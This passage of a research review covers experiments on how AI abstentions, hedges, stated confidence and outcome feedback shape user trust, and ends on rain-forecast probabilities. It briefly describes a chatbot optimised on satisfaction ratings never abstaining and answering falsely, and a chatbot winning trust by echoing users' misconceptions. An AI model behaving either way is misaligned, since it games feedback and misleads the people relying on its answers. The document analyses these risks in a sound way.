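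### How accurate the other answers seem

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. The researchers had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write true and deliberately false answers to the questions. For each question, participants saw a true answer, a false one or the sentence "I'm unable to answer that question." They got no feedback on which answers were false.

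One group saw no abstentions, two groups saw two each, and two groups saw four. In one group of each pair, the abstentions came with a reason: the AI had found too little relevant information, or the information it found was conflicting. Participants rated the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5, with these averages:

| Group | True answers | False answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 3.98 | 3.06 | 0.92 |
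| Two, no reason given | 3.86 | 3.06 | 0.80 |
| Two, with a reason | 3.89 | 3.05 | 0.84 |
| Four, no reason given | 3.92 | 3.11 | 0.81 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.91 | 3.16 | 0.75 |

Perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (F(4,594) = 0.42, p = .791). The gap in perceived accuracy between true and false answers didn't differ significantly either, so there was no clear evidence that abstentions changed how well people spotted errors.

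Participants also estimated how confident the AI was in each answer, and this measure came closest to showing inflation. They rated false answers as 3.6 points more confident, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the system sometimes abstained, but the difference was not significant.

More trust in the remaining answers would not have been warranted, because half of them were false in every group (nine of 18, eight of 16 or seven of 14). The researchers had rotated the abstentions across the questions, so an abstention was no more likely to replace a false answer than a true one, and participants who took the abstentions as a sign of careful selection would have been mistaken.

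The result is therefore only partly reassuring. It is sensible to ignore uninformative abstentions, but people might also ignore informative ones, which this experiment didn't include. The wording may also have mattered, because "I'm unable to answer that question" could pass for a safety refusal when no reason is given, and a safety refusal would give users no grounds to trust the other answers more. That can't be the whole explanation, since abstentions with a reason had no clear effect either.

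The experiment could also have missed a small rise. Responses came in random order, so some answers appeared before the first abstention and could not have been affected by it. On average, these made up a third of the answers in the groups with two abstentions and a fifth in the groups with four. The estimates are also fairly imprecise. False answers scored 0.04 points higher across the four groups with abstentions than in the group without, with a margin of error of about 0.14 points based on the published standard errors. The implied truth effect that Pennycook and colleagues measured for untagged headlines would be only about 0.04 points on this scale, so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out an effect of that size.

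Such a small rise would have done little harm here. As a rough conversion, treat a rating of 1 as never believing an answer and 5 as always believing it. Participants who saw no abstentions would then have believed about 4.6 of their nine false answers. Those who saw four abstentions received only seven false answers, so they would have had to believe 66% of them to reach the same total. That corresponds to an average rating of 3.65, far above the actual 3.11 and 3.16. However, the abstentions also removed two true answers, and the calculation leaves out what participants might have believed about the four unanswered questions.

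### Why a false answer pleased people more than none

Participants also rated their satisfaction with each response. True answers averaged about 3.8 out of 5 and false ones about 3.0, while abstentions averaged between 1.2 and 1.9. They were more satisfied with a false answer than with no answer, even though they rated false answers as less accurate than true ones.

The false answers scored about 3.1 for accuracy, close to the middle of the scale, so many participants must have thought they could be right. The result therefore does not mean that people like being told things they know to be false. The question "How satisfied are you with the AI's answer?" also fits abstentions poorly, because they contain no answer. When the researchers later asked whether participants would rather get some answer than none, the average response was 3.0, exactly neutral.

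When there were two abstentions, giving a reason for them raised participants' satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not significant. Repetition may have made the reasons less effective, since participants with four abstentions saw each of the two reasons twice.

Nahar and colleagues point to a risk in training chatbots on people's ratings of responses, as developers often do. A system trained to maximise these satisfaction scores would never abstain, because even an answer certain to be false would score about 3.0, compared with 1.9 at best for an abstention. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" also reward guessing, but only because a guess might be right.

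Participants disliked the abstentions, but they rated the systems that abstained about as highly overall as those that did not. The ratings, given at the end, covered 13 items, including competence, reliability, usefulness and whether participants intended to use the system. The systems that abstained scored 0.09 points lower on average, and the true difference could plausibly be from 0.28 points lower to 0.10 higher. Papenmeier and colleagues had found no significant drop in ratings with about 36 people in each group. This much larger sample makes a big drop unlikely, at least after a single short session.

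People with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a strong dislike of uncertainty, were an exception. The researchers measured this trait with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." High scorers rated the system that never abstained 0.41 points above the others. They were also worse at telling its true answers from its false ones. Their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for low scorers. These users may therefore be the ones who most need an AI to abstain, even though they prefer one that always answers.

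### Whether people follow the next piece of advice

Wolczynski and colleagues measured reliance directly. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or investing a retirement account. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

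One group got advice on every decision. The other group read beforehand that the AI would give advice only when it was likely to be highly valuable. On two of decisions 3 to 6, chosen at random, this group saw "No advice available." For the last two decisions, both groups got advice, and the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. The researchers recorded how often participants switched to it:

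| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |
| Everyone | 64.3% | 64.5% | +0.2 points |

The bottom row is calculated from the other two. Experts and non-experts responded to abstention in significantly different ways, although the drop among non-experts was not significant on its own. An experiment that reported only the overall average would have found no effect. But that average does not represent the general public, because the researchers recruited extra people with high and low involvement in financial decisions.

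"Expert" here means someone whose rating of their own financial skill, measured by three questions, was in the top 30%. These people were only slightly better at the task, choosing a good option on about 79% of the first two decisions, compared with 74% for everyone else. How skilled participants believed they were predicted how they responded to abstention, but their actual accuracy did not. The difference between the groups grew as the researchers made the cutoff for "expert" stricter.

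Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in the experts' acceptance more than it increased it. To see this, the researchers looked at decisions on which experts had first chosen a poor option:

| Self-rated experts | Accepted before first abstention | Accepted after it |
|---|---|---|
| AI always advised | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| AI sometimes abstained | 60.6% | 67.2% |

(For the group that always got advice, the dividing point is the first recommendation that replaced an abstention.) The two groups differed significantly only after the dividing point. But the comparison rests on just 182 decisions, and the fall from 56.7% to 41.4% was only marginally significant.

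The timing also suggests that the instructions alone did not make the experts accept more advice. The abstention group was told that any advice given would reflect "high-confidence, high-value input". If this had persuaded the experts, they should have accepted more advice from the start, but they accepted about as much as the other group until they experienced an abstention.

#### The cognitive-burden account

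Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the experts' behaviour to cognitive burden, the effort of weighing each recommendation against one's own judgement. An expert who gets advice on every decision has to do this every time and may eventually stop. After the last decision, participants rated statements such as "Understanding the AI was mentally demanding." Experts reported less burden when the AI sometimes abstained (2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), while the other participants averaged 2.81 in both conditions.

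In the researchers' statistical model, lower burden raised the experts' acceptance by only about 2.3 percentage points (plausible range 0.3 to 6.2). The total difference was 15 points, so most of the experts' response remains unexplained. The researchers nevertheless conclude that burden accounts for the effect, and they did find almost no direct effect of abstention once the model included burden. But the model assumed that any direct effect was the same for experts and for everyone else. Since acceptance rose in one group and fell in the other, a single shared effect would come out near zero whatever the cause. People who had stopped following the advice may also have remembered it as more of a burden, because they answered the questions about burden at the end.

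Disagreement is a rival explanation. On decisions where the abstention group got no advice, the other group was told to switch to a good option they had not chosen, even if their own choice was equally good. That group therefore faced about three disagreements in the first six decisions, compared with one in the abstention group. Confident people may stop listening to an AI that keeps contradicting them, sometimes over sound choices.

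Among the 55 experts who always got advice, those who encountered more disagreements did not accept significantly less advice later. But all of them had encountered at least two, so this check can't show how they would have behaved after only one. The difference between experts and others remained significant when the researchers adjusted for disagreements across the whole sample. Even so, the experiment can't fully separate the benefit of an AI admitting it has nothing to offer from the benefit of getting fewer pointless recommendations.

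#### More reliance without more confidence

After each recommendation, participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. If abstentions make the remaining advice look more carefully chosen, these ratings should have been higher when the AI sometimes abstained. For the last two decisions, experts averaged 76.5 when the AI sometimes abstained and 77.7 when it always advised. Other participants averaged 65.4 and 69.1, respectively. Neither the overall effect of abstention nor the difference between experts and others was significant.

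The written promise of high-confidence advice had no visible effect either. On the first two decisions, just after reading it, participants rated the advice 78.0 on average, compared with 78.9 in the group that hadn't read it. The experts relied on the advice more but did not trust it more.

The experiment cannot show overtrust, because the AI never gave bad advice. Accepting its alternative always improved on a poor initial choice and did no harm when the initial choice was good, so higher acceptance went with better decisions. On the last two decisions, 87% of the experts' final choices were good when the AI sometimes abstained, compared with 78% when it always advised. For the other participants, 85% were good when it sometimes abstained and 90% when it always advised. The abstentions themselves led to worse decisions because the AI was withholding sound advice. Across decisions 3 to 6,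 participants whose AI sometimes abstained made good final choices 83% of the time, compared with 91% for those who always got advice.

With an AI that makes mistakes, the same change in experts' behaviour could do harm. If their acceptance of wrong advice rose in the same proportion, from 38.2% to 53.3%, and the AI abstained at random on a quarter of decisions, experts would see a quarter fewer wrong recommendations but follow about 5% more wrong advice in total. To break even, the abstentions would have to remove at least 28% of the errors, which is only slightly better than chance. Nobody knows whether acceptance of wrong advice would rise this much, because participants never saw any.

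### Plain answers next to hedged ones

Hedges could inflate trust in the same way. If a chatbot writes "I'm not sure" before some answers, a user may take the others as certain. One participant in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time."

To see whether this was common, one can compare the plain answers in the two groups that saw hedges with the same kind of answers in the control group, where no answer carried a hedge:

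| Group | Agreed with plain answers | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Confidence in plain answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 80.9% | 88.5% | 67.0% | 3.95 |
| First-person hedges on other answers | 79.5% | 92.9% | 56.4% | 3.88 |
| Impersonal hedges on other answers | 84.7% | 94.8% | 67.2% | 3.95 |

Kim and colleagues did not test these contrasts. The figures come from separate statistical models, and the agreement rates have standard errors of 5 to 7 points, so only a large difference would mean much.

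There is no sign of a large increase in trust in the answers without hedges. Agreement with those answers was 1.4 points lower than in the control group for one group and 3.8 points higher for the other, and confidence in them hardly differed. All three groups also gave similar ratings of the system's trustworthiness, meaning its ability, honesty and good intentions. An increase would not have been warranted because the researchers placed the hedges at random, as in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

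The first-person group accepted 56.4% of the wrong plain answers, almost 11 points below the control group's rate. This is the opposite of what the implied truth effect would predict. Participants in this group reported doing their own search for 23% of the plain answers, compared with 19% of all answers in the control group. Seeing "I'm not sure" on one answer may have made people warier of the next and led them to searches that exposed some errors. Impersonal hedges did not have this effect. The group that saw them accepted more of the right plain answers than the control group did, but about the same share of the wrong ones.

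These differences could easily be due to chance. If the first is real, though, it changes what counts as a well-designed hedge. A warning that makes users check unmarked answers can be useful even when it is misplaced, if checking is easy and the system makes many mistakes.

### When the remaining content really is better

In all three experiments, the researchers placed the abstentions or hedges without regard to errors. People have more reason to trust a system that removes its mistakes, as in Do and Geyer's experiment with AI-written biographies. Human annotators had already checked each fact, so the researchers knew which parts to delete, blur or highlight.

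| Version of the text | Facts wrong in the text | Trust in the AI (1–5) | Perceived correctness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 43% | 3.22 | 3.15 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 43% | 3.23 | 2.78 |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 43% | 3.31 | 3.17 |
| Doubtful parts deleted | None | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Doubtful parts blurred | None | 3.87 | 3.78 |

Deleting and blurring the errors raised both ratings significantly above those for the other three versions. The rise was warranted and, if anything, modest. Participants rated an error-free text only 0.6 points higher for correctness than one with 43% of its facts wrong. They also did not become less careful, opening the Wikipedia link about as often with deletion (59%) and blurring (56%) as with the unaltered text (58%).

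The admission itself probably did not cause the rise, because text with deleted claims and text with blurred claims received the same average trust rating. Each deletion was a small abstention, since the mark "[..]" showed readers that something was missing. Blurring replaced a claim such as "moving to Paris in 1950" with a vaguer one such as "moving to another country in the 1950s", and readers could not tell that the original had been more precise. The simplest explanation for the rise is that participants noticed the text was more accurate, especially since they could check it against Wikipedia.

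Highlighting the doubtful parts was the most open admission of the four, but it did not increase trust in the system. Participants who saw the highlights judged 66% of the statements about the person correctly, compared with 78% for those who saw the unaltered text. The difference was not significant, but the low score is surprising because the highlights marked the errors accurately. Readers could have simply accepted whatever was not highlighted and rejected the rest. These participants seem to have trusted the unmarked content too little.

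Real systems cannot find their errors this reliably, and Do and Geyer acknowledge that they assumed accurate labels. The biographies contained 34 facts on average, of which about 15 were wrong. A detector that caught 80% of the errors and deleted nothing else would leave about three errors among 22 facts. If readers trusted this text as much as a fully corrected one, they would trust it slightly too much. With a weaker detector, they would overtrust it more, and blurring would be riskier than deletion because readers would see no sign of a problem. The experiment did not include an imperfect detector, so it does not show whether readers would notice the remaining errors.

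Labels on AI-generated images fall between these cases because they mark only some of the fakes. Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled some images "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for another, and average belief in the unlabelled images rose by about two percentage points.

Some rise in belief in the unlabelled images was also warranted, because six of those nine were real, compared with six of all 12. The spillover effect is therefore evidence that labelling some items can raise belief in others, but not that it makes people too trusting overall.

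### Where inflation appears and what remains untested

Trust in the remaining content rose when researchers had removed or labelled items that really were worse, but did not clearly rise when they had placed the admissions at random. The experiments can't establish that users could tell these cases apart, because the signals also differed in meaning. Viewers learn something definite about an image from the label "AI-generated", and deleting errors improves the text that people read. But users learn nothing about a system's other answers from "I'm unable to answer that question" unless they assume that the system abstains where it would have been wrong.

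Sample size may explain some of the contrast. The two-point spillover from image labels would be about 0.08 points on Nahar and colleagues' five-point scale. Judging from their standard errors, an experiment would need roughly 1,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small, and theirs had about 120 per group. The scales measure different things, so this comparison is rough, but it means the null result does not contradict the evidence from labels.

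None of these experiments ran the test of warranted trust that follows from Jacovi and colleagues' definition. That test would compare participants who see well-placed abstentions with participants who see random ones from the same AI. Both groups would also see some wrong answers, and the researchers would record how often participants acted on them. The researchers would need to control when the first abstention appeared so that they could compare answers before and after it. Participants would need enough knowledge or feedback to discover whether the AI abstained in the right places.

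## How trust changes with feedback and repeated use

Suppose two chatbots each get 70 of 100 questions right, and each says "I'm not sure" on 20 answers. The first is wrong on 70% of its hedged answers and 20% of its plain ones. The second is wrong on 30% of each, as expected if it hedged at random. Users can see this difference only if they learn which answers were right, because both chatbots give 80 plain answers and 20 hedged ones.

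Research on human advisors has compared people who see outcomes with people who don't.

### Confident speakers and exposed errors

In psychology, the "confidence heuristic" is people's tendency to assume that a confident speaker knows more. It is reasonable where confidence usually goes with accuracy, but it means that anyone who sounds more certain than they should can mislead people.

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested what happens when a confident speaker makes a visible mistake. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the two experiments. In the first, 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript, in which the key witness was either certain or unsure and either did or did not make an error about when a thief left a room. Students found the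 certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one. In the second, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from two witnesses and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unsure one more credible.

The error in the second experiment was unrelated to the accident, yet it changed whose account of the accident people believed. A witness who had been unsure about the mistaken detail lost less credibility on everything else than one who had been sure of it. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from similar experiments that people assume confidence is a sign of accuracy until they see how well the two match in a particular speaker.

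Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied whether people could see that match. Participants guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received an advisor's estimate and then revised their guesses. They knew that the advisor had seen a full-body picture. Confident advisors claimed to be about 95% sure and unsure ones about 30%. For five photographs in a row, the advisor was either always right or always wrong, by at least 20 pounds. Participants who learned the outcomes gave these average credibility ratings:

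| Advisor | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Right and unsure | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Wrong and unsure | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Wrong and confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Among participants who saw outcomes, accuracy mattered most, and confidence made a wrong advisor look worse. Participants in Study 2 who saw no outcomes rated confident advisors above unsure ones (3.54 against 3.20) and moved 93% of the way towards a confident advisor's estimate, compared with 60% for an unsure one. Accuracy had no effect on them, and they moved 77% of the way towards advisors who were always right and 79% towards advisors who were always wrong.

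A third group in Study 2 could learn the outcome for each photograph by giving up one lottery ticket, half the most they could earn on a photograph. Participants with an unsure advisor did this an average of 1.58 times out of five, and those with a confident advisor only 0.63 times, even though a confident advisor's errors would have surprised them more.

The same habit would distort what people learn about a chatbot. A user who checks mainly the hedged answers will miss errors in the plain ones. The user may find that six of 20 hedged answers were wrong but, without an error rate for plain answers, can't tell whether hedged answers are wrong more often. Kim and colleagues' participants did check some plain answers, though less often than hedged ones.

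### Uncertain advice and unsure advisors

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, distinguished advisors' statements about their own uncertainty ("I'm not sure") from statements about how uncertain an event is ("there is a 70% chance"). In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, made their own forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisors. They judged advisors who were "not sure" less favourably than confident ones, but did not judge advisors less favourably for giving a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one result was "more likely" than another.

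According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, most participants choosing between advisors leaned towards the one whose advice included uncertainty. The one exception was the word "probably", which people disliked when an otherwise confident advisor used it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later added confidence intervals to numerical advice. In all but one of those studies, participants were at least somewhat more likely to choose the advisor's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, although the difference was not always significant.

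This may help explain why first-person hedges made Kim and colleagues' participants less willing to use the AI again, while impersonal hedges did not. It also means a chatbot could express uncertainty as ranges or probabilities without losing much goodwill. Whether the extra persuasion is warranted depends on whether the ranges usually contain the right answer. Until somebody checks, an advisor who gives ranges that are far too narrow might gain as much influence as one whose ranges are reliable.

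Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers, who tend to reason a question through before they answer, saw moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain. This is sensible, since an expert should sound less sure about a stock price than about tomorrow's sunrise. But these people are judging how much confidence the question allows, and an advisor who knows nothing can imitate the right tone.

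### Agreement as a substitute for outcomes

People who never see outcomes still have their own opinions, and they can notice how often an advisor agrees with them. If a person is right with probability *a* on yes-or-no questions and an advisor is independently right with probability *b*, they agree with probability

*a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

On yes-or-no questions, someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an advisor who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%. A 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an eight-point difference in agreement. Someone who is guessing will agree with every advisor half the time, so they can't use agreement to judge an advisor's accuracy. Many people who ask a chatbot a question are in this position.

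In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) ran three experiments in which participants decided which of two briefly displayed boxes held more dots. They adjusted the difficulty so that each participant answered correctly about 71% of the time. After each decision, a recorded voice gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer and their stated confidence. Half the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong.

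The first experiment, with 46 people, comes closest to testing whether users can learn what a hedge means. Each of four advisors said "I'm sure" half the time and "I think" the other half. Two were always right when they said "I'm sure". For the other two, the phrase was unrelated to accuracy. Over 100 encounters with each advisor, participants came to trust and follow the first pair more. "I'm sure" also influenced participants more than "I think" did, and this difference was larger for the advisors whose wording was informative.

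Surprisingly, the feedback tone made no reliable difference to any of this. Participants who never heard it were also more influenced by accurate advisors and by those whose confidence was informative. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people give an advisor's agreement or disagreement more weight when they are confident in their own answer. If a participant is certain that the left box held more dots, they trust an advisor less for being "sure" it was the right box, but if they were guessing, the disagreement has little effect. But with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from feedback. The larger effect of "I'm sure" from informative advisors was significant on its own only in the group that heard the tone.

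Agreement can substitute for outcomes only if the advisor and the participant make their mistakes independently. In the second experiment, also with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung removed that independence. Advisors were right on 80% or 60% of trials and, separately, agreed with the participant on 80% or 60%. The inaccurate but agreeable advisor tended to endorse the participant's mistakes.

Participants without feedback gave higher trust ratings to advisors who agreed with them, and the advisors' accuracy had no detectable effect on those ratings. Accurate advisors did influence these participants' answers somewhat more, though agreement had the larger effect. Participants who received feedback, given as a tone, trusted accurate advisors more. They also trusted advisors more when they agreed, even though the feedback was enough to judge the advisors' accuracy.

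The third experiment compared advisors with the same accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement. The advisor who agreed mostly when participants were already confident received the highest average rating without feedback and the lowest with it. A chatbot that repeats a popular misconception could gain trust in the same way, because people who hold the misconception will count the error in its favour. They might think less of the chatbot if it correctly hedged or disagreed.

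### When an AI is confidently wrong

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tracked how people's trust in an AI changed from one question to the next. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer from a simulated AI and a confidence percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could not look up the answers and had little besides the percentage to base their judgement on.

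In its normal mode, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence ranged from 45% to 85% on right answers and from 20% to 55% on wrong ones. After ten normal questions, one group saw the AI give five wrong answers in a row, each with at least 70% confidence, and then saw 45 more normal questions. That group bet an average of 5 cents and its judgements were right 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw only normal questions.

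Participants bet on their own judgement, including when they thought the AI was wrong. A lower bet therefore indicates that they trusted the confidence score less as a guide, whether it was high or low. A hedge is useful only if people trust it in this way.

In a further experiment, Dhuliawala and colleagues varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judgements right, up to question 40 | Judgements right, after question 40 |
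|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single bad answer had no significant effect on betting, but after five, bets had not recovered by the end of the session, even though the accuracy of people's judgements had. In the last 20 questions, people who had seen five confident errors were right 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had seen none, but they still bet about 1.5 cents less. Wins and losses were the same size, so people trying to earn the most should have bet the full 10 cents whenever their judgement was more likely to be right than wrong.

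Underconfidence also lowered earnings. Another group saw five correct answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell less than after confident errors, but they then earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 with neither. Making an advisor hedge its correct answers is therefore a poor way for developers to protect users' trust in its stated confidence.

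The loss of trust also spread across subjects. When the confident errors came only on mathematics questions, or only on trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. In Lee and See's terms, this is trust with limited specificity. Generalizing in this way might be reasonable for a user who knows nothing about how the system works, but it is a mistake if the system is sound on one subject and weak on another.

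The game took under seven minutes on average, and each outcome appeared immediately. A person who gets five confidently wrong answers over several months may react less strongly, or may never notice the errors.

### A week of uncertain earnings estimates

Outcomes come more slowly in real work and matter more. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 American gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food through apps, a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers used it for seven days within two weeks and reported each evening how their earnings compared with the estimate. The tool presented the estimates in one of four ways. "Reliance" in the table is the estimated share of days after which a driver kept using the tool at least as much as before.

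| Presentation | Trust before use (1–5) | Trust on day 1 | Trust over the week | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weekly figure | 3.34 | 3.67 | 3.16 | 32% |
| Daily figures | 3.63 | 3.06 | 3.08 | 60% |
| Range from bad to good | 4.18 | 3.87 | 3.52 | 50% |
| Range with hedged wording | 3.37 | 3.22 | 2.77 | 59% |

The mildly hedged wording replaced "It is estimated that you will earn" with "On average, based on historical data, a driver following this schedule will earn". Drivers who saw it reported significantly less trust than those who saw plain ranges, both before they began and over the week. Yet they seemed to rely on the tool more than most, and Chen and colleagues conclude that hedging made drivers more willing to rely on it even when trust was low.

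That conclusion is shaky. Only 33 drivers completed all seven days, and the researchers counted a missed survey as a decision not to rely on the tool, so a driver who was too busy to fill in a form was counted the same as one who had given up on the estimates. Dropout also affects the trust scores, because drivers who left could no longer report low trust, and more of them left the groups with a single weekly figure or a plain range. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that trust was already lower in the hedged group on the first day, when dropout was still similar across groups, so dropout can't explain the whole difference in trust.

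The comparison behind the conclusion also doesn't isolate the effect of hedging. Reliance was significantly higher with hedged ranges than with a single weekly figure, but those two designs differ in both the range and the wording. Hedged and plain ranges differ only in wording, and the difference in reliance between them was nine points, which was not significant. Each group had only about 13 drivers.

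The clearer result is that drivers trusted the tool more, and kept using it more, when they felt they had earned at least as much as it predicted. Chen and colleagues describe this as perceived accuracy, but a $100 estimate is also inaccurate if the driver makes $150. A tool could gain this kind of trust by predicting low. Feedback makes warranted trust possible, but people may still respond to whether they earned more than predicted rather than to how accurate the prediction was.

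Interviews with seven drivers suggest that ranges can cause problems of their own. Several drivers paid more attention to the optimistic end than to the average, and one lost trust because the pessimistic end seemed unbelievably low. The range was meant to cover most drivers, but this driver judged it against one person's experience. Three also said that the first day or two determined how willing they were to follow the tool for the rest of the week.

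### When chatbot users question an answer

Biswas and Lin analysed ordinary chat logs from two existing collections, ShareChat and WildChat. In 368,644 cases, a user replied to an answer that contained something checkable. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these cases, and carried on without doing so in the rest.

Users questioned uncertain answers only slightly more than other answers. Relative to carrying on, they were about 10% more likely to ask for support and 4% more likely to dispute the answer. For example, a ratio of 10 users asking for support to every 70 carrying on would become 11 to 70 after an uncertain answer. Both kinds of reply were roughly twice as likely after a partial refusal. These are correlations, and an answer may sound uncertain because it responds to the kind of question where people would query the answer anyway.

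Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations, because some people or tasks involve more of it from the start. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users in the top tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. Someone who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but most of that gap reflects differences between conversations rather than growing suspicion. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the gap was close to zero in conversations with at least five exchanges and about four points in those with at least ten. A correction for short conversations raised the first estimate to 7.6 points.

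The logs don't record whether any answer was right. Asking "Are you sure?" is also a weak check, because the reply comes from the same system that produced the answer. Outside evidence was rarely available. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or other authorities, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address.

### What it takes to learn the meaning of an admission

A user can learn what "I'm not sure" means from a particular chatbot by seeing whether enough of its hedged and plain answers turn out to be right, provided the chatbot's behavior doesn't change in the meantime. In the earlier example, the chatbot gets 60% of questions right, and 57% of its hedged answers and 33% of its plain ones are wrong. A user would have to see about 80 outcomes before that difference reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck. More accurate chatbots are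 harder to learn about in this way because their errors are rarer. If the chatbot gets 90% right but still hedges 40% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, the user needs about 280 outcomes. Abstentions are even harder to learn about, since a withheld answer has no outcome to check.

A reworded prompt or a new model can change both how often a chatbot admits ignorance and how often it is wrong. A user who had learned how much to rely on the old admissions would then have to start again. Trust can also change without feedback. In Wolczynski and colleagues' study, participants who rated themselves as experts accepted less advice as the session went on, although they never found out whether the advice was good.

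Nobody has measured how often everyday use meets these conditions. Programming probably comes closest, since code that fails usually does so within minutes. Biswas and Lin found heavy questioning in 14.0% of the longer conversations that began with a request for technical help, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. Uncertainty also had its most distinct effect in technical help. Users there were 8% more likely to ask for support after an uncertain answer and 14% less likely to dispute it, as if they took the hedge as an invitation to work on the problem together. Weather forecasting provides even more regular feedback, because each day's forecast can soon be checked against the actual weather.

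Health questions rarely give users clear feedback on an advisor's answers. If a chatbot says it isn't sure whether a rash needs treatment and the rash clears up in a week, the user still doesn't know whether the doubt was justified, because many rashes clear up without treatment. A developer could publish how often the chatbot's hedged and unhedged answers turn out to be wrong, since users can't collect this data themselves.

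## What weather forecasting shows about stating uncertainty

Meteorologists state their uncertainty as probabilities and can soon check them against the weather. Routine forecasts in the United States have included the probability of rain since 1965, so researchers have had decades to study how the public interprets and uses these numbers.

### What a 30% chance of rain means

A 30% chance of rain tomorrow means that when conditions are like today's, at least a small measurable amount of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. It doesn't indicate how long or how widely it will rain. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities whether it meant rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, for 30% of the time or in 30% of the region. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose "days", the correct reading. Only a fifth to a third of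 people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did, and "time" was the most common answer in each.

People who had lived with such forecasts for a larger share of their lives were more likely to choose the correct reading, but the correlation was only 0.2. Watching whether it rains can teach people how seriously to take "30%" without teaching them what it is a percentage of. Official explanations sometimes added to the confusion, as when the Dutch meteorological institute's website explained a chance of 30% to 70% as rain "in some places".

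The misreading had little effect on when people said they would carry an umbrella. On average, those who chose "days" would take one at a 56% chance of rain, those who chose "time" at 54%, and those who chose "region" at 51%. People can apparently use a probability sensibly even when they misunderstand its definition.

A single day can't show that a 30% forecast was wrong, so researchers check a forecaster's calibration over many days, much as they do with an AI's stated confidence. An invented record for one year might look like this:

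| Stated chance of rain | Days | Rainy days expected | Rainy days observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 22 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 31 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 27 |
| 80% | 25 | 20 | 20 |

This forecaster does well at 10%, 30% and 80%, but it rained on 68% of the 40 days with a 50% forecast. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, so the forecaster should probably have forecast a higher chance of rain on those days. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from American forecasting programmes that real forecasters can state such probabilities reliably.

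### When a small chance justifies action

A probability is useful because people can compare it with what they stand to lose. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*. Someone who skips the precaution loses *p* × *L* on average, where *p* is the probability of the event. Taking the precaution is therefore cheaper on average when

*p* > *C* / *L*

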